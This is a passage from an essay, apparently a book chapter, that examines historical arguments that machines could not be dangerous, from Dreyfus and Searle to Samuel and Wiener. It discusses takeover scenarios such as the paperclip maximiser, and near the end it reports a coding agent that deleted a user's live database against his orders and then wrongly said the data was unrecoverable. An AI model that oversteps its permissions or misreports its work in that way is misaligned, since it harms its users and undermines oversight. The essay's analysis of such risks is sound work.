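Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught, answered the 1965 report at length and with some venom in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert said he was concerned with Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions, which Papert's own "maiden Aunt Agatha" also believed.

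Papert gave names to two of the mistakes. The "superhuman human fallacy" is to demand of machines what people cannot do either. Most bettors do not know about the jockey's quarrel, and they lose money on the race. The "unthinkable fallacy" is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot think of any. Papert's answer to the circle of words and contexts was a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
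x − y = 99

A schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1, even though neither number can be determined before the other. A program can also solve for several unknowns together when each depends on the others.

He also caught Dreyfus in factual errors. Dreyfus had attributed the success of checkers programs to their ability to explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. With about seven legal moves a turn, that makes 7²⁰ sequences, or roughly 80 quadrillion, and a computer examining a million a second would need about 2,500 years. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and made no prediction.

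Papert's most important criticism was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from small experiments on the machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Papert distinguished four barriers to building an intelligent robot: absolute limits on what any machine can compute, gaps in theory, lack of money and equipment, and lack of talented people. Stalled projects are evidence of some barrier, but they don't show which. Papert expected an intelligent system to need a great deal of knowledge, so he mostly blamed the lack of money and people.

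### What Dreyfus got right

Papert's reasoning was sounder, but Dreyfus turned out to be mostly right about the prospects for the programs researchers were then writing. In 1966 Papert had planned to have a group of summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". Computers did not recognise objects in ordinary photographs at all reliably until the 2010s. For Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, people spent decades writing down common sense as logical statements. They wrote millions of them, and exceptions multiplied much as Dreyfus had said they would, but Cyc still did not have the everyday understanding of a child.

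So he was largely right about hand-written symbolic systems. His mistake was to assume that if nobody can write a skill down as rules, no digital computer can have it. A neural network can learn such a skill from data. Its programmers write a procedure that adjusts its weights to reduce its errors, and the skill develops in the weights. The network still follows exact rules when it multiplies and adds, but there may be no rules anyone could state for the skill itself. A language model has no instruction for when a horse's allergies matter, but mentioning goldenrod in a question about a race changes the numbers from which it computes the answer.

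The same design handles the circular dependence between words and their contexts. A language model starts by turning each word into a list of numbers that serves as a provisional meaning. It then revises each list dozens of times, using the lists for other words in the passage. The list for "bank" changes differently depending on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby. No word needs a settled meaning before the process starts, much as in Papert's equations.

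Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks fit that description rather well, but they run on ordinary digital chips, and Dreyfus thought such a machine would have to be entirely different. In the 1992 edition of his book, he took neural networks seriously as an alternative to rules, though he doubted they would generalise from examples as people do.

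Papert didn't foresee this development either. He mocked "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Today's networks start with random weights and organise themselves during training. He was right, however, that the size of the machines mattered enormously.

### The record since

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon's forecast came true thirty years late. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it won mostly by the brute enumeration that Dreyfus had thought inadequate. He had predicted that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". Go tested his ideas more directly, because it has too many positions for enumeration to work well and players rely heavily on a feel for the board. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that learned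 from human games and from playing itself, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Mathematics took longer. Programs had proved a few new theorems by the 1990s, but none as famous as the problems solved in 2026. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, only one had been solved by the start of 2026, and two more were solved that year with the help of AI.

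In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and give infinite speeds. The release set off a quarrel over how much credit people deserved. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, calls the announcement a turning point. Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, had not predicted anything of the kind and did not believe it had happened until she saw it herself in July. By September AI models could solve some problems that she had failed to solve, sometimes from a single request.

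On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no ordinary paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

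The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

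Some philosophers deny that this is a proof in the full sense. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight and understanding. That understanding has lagged. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is still a draft, and it reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright. But whether people can follow a proof is a separate question from whether a machine can find one. Alpöge's result also took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

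None of this refutes Lucas. Lean is a formal system, so if it is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable in Lean. A machine with a limit of the kind Lucas described can still prove theorems that people had failed to prove for 167 years.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The same models still make mistakes that few people would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

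The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when Kelly and colleagues required models to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries, the average for the five fell to 85.8 percent. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time has only an 89 percent chance of getting four independent answers right. But the lower figure matters to people who want to leave a machine to work unattended.

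Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. Dreyfus would have some reason to feel vindicated, since he regarded pattern recognition as the deepest of the field's problems. Two qualifications apply, though. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. The weakness doesn't extend to all visual tasks, either. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, people correctly answered 71.3 percent of questions that involved judging whether objects were within a certain distance, against 85.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. (People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.)

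Dreyfus's table allowed for no program in the non-formal area, but a program has scored 97 percent on questions chosen to be difficult for machines. The remaining problem is reliability, and nobody has shown that it is a permanent limit.

### What a real limit would imply

If one of these arguments had shown that some task lies beyond every program, then nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains. To conclude that machines pose no danger, a critic would again need the premise that a machine must match us to harm us. Wiener's bottle factory already counts against that premise, and so does a computer virus that can shut down a hospital but do almost nothing else.

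How much a limit on programs reduces the risk depends on which tasks it covers. If Dreyfus had been right that digital computers could never handle ordinary language or unfamiliar situations, a digital version of Bostrom's superintelligence would have been impossible, and people would have had good reason to worry less about it. A program's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence gives no such reason, because seizing money, computers or power doesn't require such a proof, and people may well have the same inability.

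Unreliability is not very reassuring either, because an attacker may need a machine to succeed only once, while a user who depends on it needs it to be right every time. A program with a 5 percent chance of breaking into any given company's network has a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one of sixty, if its chances at different companies are independent.

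## Symbols without understanding

Critics who argued from Gödel's theorem, or from the stalled projects Dreyfus cited, said there were tasks no program could do. Other critics accepted that a machine could do the task but denied that it understood what it was doing. On their view, a computer that writes a good letter has only moved symbols around by rule and doesn't understand what the letter means.

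### The sonnet and the tortoise

In his Lister Oration, delivered in London on 9 June 1949, the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, not "by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. He called making a machine signal pleasure at its successes "an easy contrivance", but he thought that no mechanism could feel that pleasure.

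The Times reported the lecture and asked Turing's laboratory for a reply. Gonçalves recounts in *Can machines think?* that Turing told the newspaper he did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets. Turing added that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

Jefferson also made a prediction about behaviour. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter had proposed an electromechanical tortoise that would shrink from bright lights and loud noises. Jefferson expected it to fool some onlookers, but thought a real tortoise would quickly find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". An experiment with a real tortoise could test this, but no similar experiment could show whether a machine felt the sonnet it wrote, because a machine that felt nothing might write the same poem. Critics of AI have continued to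 make both kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph.

In 1950 Turing answered Jefferson's demand for a sonnet by imagining an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiner asks a machine whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call sustained answers like these an easy contrivance. A critic who still demanded proof that the machine had feelings would have no better proof of other people's feelings.

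An early reply in the journal *Philosophy*, also called *Can machines think*, objected that we would be reluctant to admit that a parrot exercised conscious thought, even if it talked and argued like a man.

*The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the minutes of a Manchester seminar held in October 1949, records that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi placed meaning, or the "Semantic Function", outside any system of formal rules. He argued that one can completely specify a machine but not a mind. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that finding out the program of even quite a simple machine would be impossible, so we are no worse off with the brain.

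Jefferson did not offer any of this as a reason to feel safe. He feared that the idea of thinking like machines would serve political dogmas and weaken religious belief. In a 1960 postscript, quoted in Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, he called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions".

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle turned the complaint about meaning into an argument. His target was the kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers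 held that such a program literally understands the story. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) called this position "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as a tool for studying the mind.

John Searle asked readers to suppose that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching symbols in one to symbols in the other. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the shapes he hands back answers, and the English rules a program. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, although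 he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

The argument that Searle draws from this has four steps:

1. A program handles symbols purely by their form, or syntax.
2. To understand a language is to grasp what its symbols mean, or their semantics.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give anyone their meaning, as the man in the room shows.
4. Therefore running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

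Searle stated the conclusion in terms of intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way thoughts are about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. He argued that the symbols in a computer are about something only for the people who write the program and read the output. He accepted that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines that think. But he thought understanding depends on the brain's biology and not on its program, much as making milk depends on the biology of the body.

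The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had used almost the same idea in a 1961 short story. In it, a stadium full of people act as the switches and memory cells of a computer, and together they translate a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many of Searle's critics answered that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle replied that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. He added that if we say such a system understands, it is hard to see why we shouldn't say the same of a stomach, since one can also describe digestion as information processing.

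Searle's first answer is too quick, because a man may fail to understand something that a system running inside him does understand. In the same way, an office computer can run an old console game by imitating the console, even though its own operating system can't run the game. But Searle was right that this shows only that such understanding is possible. His critics' main evidence that the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

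Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle replied that this gives up the claim that understanding is a matter of symbols alone. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives would come from the camera, and some of those he hands back would drive the motors, but he wouldn't know this and would learn no Chinese. He gave a similar answer to the proposal that a program simulate every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker. A man could carry out the simulation by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

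Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, wrote two decades later that the overwhelming majority of commentators still thought the argument "dead wrong", though they have never agreed on what the error is.

The dispute about risk doesn't depend on whether machines can understand, because Searle assumed perfect performance. He argued that a system could match a native speaker's inputs and outputs exactly and still understand nothing, so his thought experiment cannot count against claims about what machines can do. The robot with Searle inside it walks about and hammers nails without understanding anything, and it could still injure someone in its way.

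### Searle's review of Bostrom

In October 2014 Searle used the argument against Bostrom's book. He concluded in The New York Review of Books that we face no "real danger" of such machines turning on us and killing us of their own accord. Written out in full, his reasoning is:

1. Computers only manipulate symbols by their form.
2. Manipulating symbols is not enough for consciousness.
3. So computers are not conscious.
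4. Without consciousness there are no real beliefs, desires or motives.
5. So a superintelligent computer could have no real motive to destroy us.
6. A computer with no real motive to destroy us will not set out to destroy us.
7. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers setting out to destroy us.

Philosophers dispute the early lines. Line 2, for example, goes further than the Chinese room does, since something may be conscious without understanding a language, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* observes that a robot might have the consciousness and desires of a dog without understanding any language. But line 6 is the linking premise, and Searle did little to defend it.

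If "set out" means to form a conscious intention, line 6 is true by definition, but line 7 rules out only conscious attacks. If it means to carry out a plan that ends with people dead, line 6 needs evidence, and Searle's own examples count against it. He accepted that computers without consciousness can fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess, and he found it easy to imagine robots that "a conscious mind" had programmed to kill every human in sight. He therefore accepted that a machine with no real motives could carry out a massacre, and denied only that it would start one without a person behind it.

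The denial does not account for mistakes. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply from MIRI, a California research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012, defective code in the firm's algorithms made millions of trades in 45 minutes and cost it $440 million, though neither the algorithms nor the programmers wanted to ruin the firm.

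Bostrom had set the question of consciousness aside. MIRI quotes him as calling his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee. In a footnote he wrote that, contrary to Searle, a machine could have true intentionality, but that this "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". Searle's review mentions neither passage.

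Searle also wrote that if a machine's inner processes are not right, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, answered that Searle had this backwards, since the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle's remark makes sense for building an artificial brain, which was his subject, but Hibbard is right about the danger. Searle himself explained that an artificial heart, unlike a computer model of one, is a real heart because it pumps blood. By the same standard, a computer that empties a bank account really steals, which is what matters to the account holder.

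The argument fails even if, as a defender of line 6 might say, planning well enough to defeat humanity requires consciousness. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out, as MIRI concedes. But if it's true, then a computer that plans that well is conscious, and line 3 is false. Someone could still insist that no computer will ever plan that well, but this is a claim about capability, which the Chinese room doesn't support.

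### Desires with a z

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, gives the fullest reply to the review. He grants Searle the Chinese room argument and shows that it still does not rule out danger from machines.

Häggström starts from Searle's concession that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. Even if Searle is right that such a duplicate would have no consciousness, beliefs or desires, Häggström argues, it must still contain structures that play the same role in producing behaviour as beliefs and desires do in the person. He calls these z-beliefs and z-desires. The z stands for zombie, the philosopher's name for a being that acts just like a person but has no inner experience.

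People form new beliefs and desires all the time, such as the belief that Manchester United will win the league next year or the desire to wipe out humanity. The duplicate behaves as the person would, so it can form the corresponding z-belief and z-desire. Searle has to accept this or withdraw his concession.

Häggström also offers a computer chess example for readers who find brain duplicates far-fetched. A chess program scores each position using many adjustable numbers, which it tunes by playing fast games against versions of itself and keeping the numbers that win. Its ultimate z-desire is to win. After tuning, it may give a high score to having both rooks on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns, when the pawns stand in a certain way. It has then formed a z-desire to double its rooks there, which no programmer told it to do, and it tends to do so in such positions. The opponent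 still loses, even if the program makes only z-choices and plays only z-chess.

Häggström then applies this to Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose original objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people will try to stop it from turning the galaxy into paperclips, so it forms the instrumental goal of removing them. Searle would say that it has only z-desires and makes only z-decisions. Häggström asks why this machine couldn't form z-desires without supervision if chess programs can.

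One can object that even simple, harmless machines have z-desires. A thermostat has a z-desire to keep the room at 20 degrees, but it is harmless because it can do only one thing and cannot respond if someone unplugs the heater. A chess program, by contrast, can respond to whatever its opponent tries, within the limits of the board.

The chess example shows that a lack of consciousness would not prevent a real machine from forming a z-desire to harm someone, but not that a machine would form one. Why a harmless objective might lead to harmful goals is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the machine feels anything.

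### Additions and multiplications

Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, reached a conclusion like Searle's with a more technical argument. In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, Kosko (2015) wrote that machines don't think; they approximate functions, which means that they turn inputs into outputs. A calculator's square-root button turns 9 into 3, and a neural network trained to recognize your face turns a picture that contains it into 1 and any other picture into 0.

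Kosko pointed out that backpropagation, the usual method for training such networks, dates from the 1970s or earlier. It adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. He saw no thought at any step, and argued that since the algorithms consist mainly of vast numbers of additions and multiplications, they are unlikely to "suddenly wake up one day and take over the world".

The essay has held up rather well as a forecast of technology. Engineers still train the leading models by backpropagation, and much of the progress since 2015 has come from running it on far more hardware, though new network designs mattered more than Kosko expected. The essay's conclusion about danger doesn't follow from this. No single step of Deep Blue's search amounted to playing chess, but the steps together beat Kasparov. Describing a machine as "approximating a function" also sets no upper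 limit on its ability. For example, one function takes a description of a company's computer network and returns the next command an expert hacker would type, and a machine that approximates this function closely enough can break into the network.

The amount of arithmetic matters more than its simplicity. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or about 200 billion operations. A man in Searle's room doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 6,300 years to write the first token. Modern chips do the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second. The man understands nothing, and perhaps the chips don't either, but only the chips are fast enough to harm us before we notice.

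Like Searle's review, Kosko's phrase about waking up depends on the premise that a machine would have to become conscious before it could take over anything.

### Parrots and predicted words

By 2021 language models could write fluent paragraphs, and the old complaint had a new name, "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. The paper warns that large models use a great deal of energy and absorb the prejudices of their training data, and that readers will find meanings in the text that nobody put there. People have nevertheless used the phrase to dismiss the models.

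The year before, Bender and Alexander Koller had made a more definite claim. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages. Then one islander reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because it has never seen a stick or a bear. They put a similar question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got nonsense.

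Later models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender of the octopus argument can fairly reply that these models were trained on thousands of pages about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages, and that many of them also learned from pictures. But in making either point, the defender concedes that a machine can learn from data to give such advice, whether or not we decide that it understands what the words mean.

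Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna took the argument further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They call language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and treat fear of a machine takeover as another form of industry hype that distracts people from present harms such as surveillance and worse jobs. Those harms are real, and recognizing them requires no theory of meaning. Their dismissal of takeover risk is weaker, because what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it understands.

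Many people make this argument more briefly by saying that a language model "only predicts the next word". This is a nearly correct description of how the model writes. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. But "only" is misleading, because a model needs some way of working out 354,768 to predict reliably what comes after "7,391 × 48 =". The phrase also leaves out that developers now reward models for solving mathematical problems and writing code that passes tests, as well as for predicting text that people wrote.

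### What experiments can settle

The best evidence of what a language model does between one word and the next comes from looking inside it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models, though it produced one word at a time, had chosen the rhyme for a couplet before it began the second line. The first line ended in "grab it", and the researchers found internal activity that represented "rabbit", the word that went on to end the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

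The same study also offers some support for the sceptics. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had learned how to add separately from how people explain addition.

Other work in 2025 found similar gaps. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues reported in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that models defined concepts correctly 94 percent of the time but often failed to apply them. One model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets until it predicted them accurately. When they tested whether it had learned the law of gravity, the forces it implied followed a nonsensical law that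 differed for each sample of solar systems.

These results bear on "understanding" in the sense of being able to use an idea consistently in new situations. Experiments can measure this ability, which comes in degrees, and current models have a good deal of it, with odd gaps. Searle used the word to mean a conscious grasp of what the symbols are about, which no experiment of this kind can test for. He would have said that even a model that always rhymed correctly was manipulating symbols without understanding them, like the person in his Chinese room.

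Capability is easier to settle than understanding. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's imitation game with five-minute typed conversations. Interrogators talked to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time, and picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time when it was prompted to play a particular kind of character. This result weakens Jefferson's remark about the disappointing tortoise, but Searle could accept it without changing his mind, because his thought experiment already assumed a program that performed better.

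Results from 2026 divide in the same way. Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis under expert guidance, and the maintainers of Lean certified it. This showed what a model could do, but some philosophers denied that it was a proof in the full sense because it gave people too little understanding. The best models still sometimes get easy picture questions wrong, which is evidence of a limit on what they can do reliably. A critic arguing that machines are too weak to be dangerous should cite results of that kind, and be ready to give up the argument if the scores improve.

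Even if Bender and Hanna are right that the machines understand nothing, the machines are not necessarily safe, because companies now let them act as well as write. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission. Lemkin recovered the records, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

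## Machines that do only what they are told

Some critics were willing to concede that machines could have almost any ability, because they thought an obedient machine would be safe. They argued that a computer follows its program and people write the program, so a computer can do nothing that people have not decided on. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation called this view of computers the "obedient slave".

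### Lovelace's remark

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was warning readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers, and wasn't discussing whether it was safe. She knew what ordering a machine involved, since in the same note she set out, operation by operation, how the engine could calculate a difficult series of numbers.

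Turing replied in 1950 that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought the belief that machines cannot surprise people came from wrongly assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians.

A short program can show the error. It takes a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The programmer's instructions determine these results, but few people would guess them.

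Lovelace's remark still has defenders. In *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, Mark Halpern argues that the computer cannot think and is valuable for that reason, because it preserves our own thoughts in a form that a machine can execute. The surprises Turing described show only that programmers may not know what their programs will do. They don't refute Halpern's argument, and they aren't frightening either.

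### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener thought this ignorance could be dangerous. In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May, he said that we should reject "in its entirety" the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and may be "both effective and dangerous" when they do. He conceded that people might in principle understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its work.

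His main example was a checkers program. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it was markedly better than its programmer and had therefore escaped from the programmer's "completely effective control".

That man was Arthur Samuel of IBM, and he disagreed. He answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in a passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". If a machine seems to have intentions, they are the programmer's own, specified in advance, or else "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also supplied. (Samuel added that a machine has no will, which is a separate argument.)

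The reply reached the public as reassurance. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page headlined "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

Both men were arguing about the same real program, and its author had published a detailed description of it. Disputes about machine intelligence are often harder to settle because they concern hypothetical machines.

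### How the checkers program learned

By 1952 Samuel had a program that could play checkers against a person. He kept improving it by hand and, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, wondered whether the machine could make the improvements itself. He reported the results in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

No computer could examine every possible game. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10⁴⁰, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three and at most twenty, and scored each position at the end of that search. It then worked backwards, assuming its opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine.

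Suppose the machine has two possible moves. After move A, the opponent can choose between positions that the machine scores at +6 and −4. After move B, the choices are +2 and +1. Move A leads to the best result only if the opponent cooperates. The machine rates each move by its worst outcome, −4 for A and +1 for B, so it plays B.

The score was a weighted sum of board features. One was the machine's advantage in pieces, and the program took sixteen others at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had drawn up. Some of those on the list came from the advice of good players. Others had little to do with that advice, including one Samuel had found more or less by accident, which measured how widely the pieces were spread about a diagonal of the board.

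To learn the weights, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same scoring formula throughout a game, while Alpha changed its formula as it played. If Alpha scored a position at 5, then looked further ahead and found it was worth 9, the first score had been too low. Alpha then gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it.

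Alpha made these corrections indirectly. For each feature, it kept a running correlation between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of the error, and it set the weights from these correlations. For example, if one feature had a correlation of 0.7 and another 0.2, the ratio was 3.5. The program rounded this down to 3 and gave the first feature 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second. From time to time, it also replaced the worst-performing feature with one from the reserve list.

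When Alpha won a game, Beta copied Alpha's formula. When Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck.

The program played very badly at first. Around the twentieth game, fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the twenty-eighth it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. In a second series with an improved procedure, it detected after 13 or 14 games that many of its weights had started with the wrong sign and had made it treat advantages as drawbacks. Its openings remained weak, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a corner. But Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote the program.

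### Two meanings of "told"

Who decided how this program would play? The answer differs from one part to another:

| Part of the player | What settled it |
|---|---|
| The rules of checkers | Samuel |
| The list of possible features | Samuel |
| That it is good to have more pieces | Samuel |
| The procedure for adjusting the weights | Samuel |
| Which sixteen features were in use | The procedure, from the games |
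| The sign and size of their weights | The procedure, from the games |
| The move in a given position | The search, using those weights |

Samuel's reply to Wiener is correct in one sense. Everything in the lower rows follows entirely from the upper rows and the moves of any human opponents, by steps that a person could in principle repeat with a pencil.

But that only means the program determined the result. To answer Wiener, Samuel needed the stronger claim that the programmer foresaw the result, or at least wanted it. He did not foresee the weights, because if he had known good values he could have typed them in. He explained in the paper's introduction that the purpose of the research was to spare programmers from specifying methods in "minute and exact detail".

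The dismissal depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "only does what it is told", which can mean that a machine does only what its program determines or only what its programmer wanted. People who use the phrase usually defend the first claim, which is true, and draw conclusions from the second, which would be reassuring but is false. The first claim is not reassuring if nobody knows what the program will make the machine do.

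Samuel wrote that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. His own program shows another possibility. It followed his instructions and found good weights that he didn't know, and accepting this requires no view about magic or the human will.

Wiener also went too far in arguing that because Samuel could not predict the program, he could not fully control it. Samuel could stop it, change its settings, or restore an earlier set of weights by hand, and he did some of this when the learning went wrong. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener later used Samuel's program to discuss whether a creator can play "a significant game with his own creature". A creator clearly can, and can lose, but losing a game of checkers to a machine is very different from losing control of it, and Wiener needed other examples to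 connect the two.

### Obeying and still doing harm

Wiener's better examples are of machines that do exactly what their owners asked. In an essay he drafted for The New York Times in 1949, quoted by Freethink, he predicted that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". He liked to illustrate this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

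The bottle factory that bankrupts its owner is the commercial version. Wiener's military version is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. At the time, missiles were replacing bombers, which cut the time for an irrevocable decision from two or three hours to a few minutes (Hong, 2004, *Man and Machine in the 1960s*). The machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and so from whatever rules the designers used to decide who had won.

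Suppose the rules give 3 points for each enemy missile base destroyed and take away 1 for each base lost. If the machine holds its fire, it scores 0. If it starts a war that destroys 100 bases on each side, it scores 300 − 100 = 200. The rules assign no points to cities, so the machine learns to start the war. Wiener called this a "nominal victory on points" that sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its own survival.

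In each of these cases the machine does harm by following its instructions. A factory manager who disobeyed orders by stopping the line when the warehouse was full would have saved the owner money.

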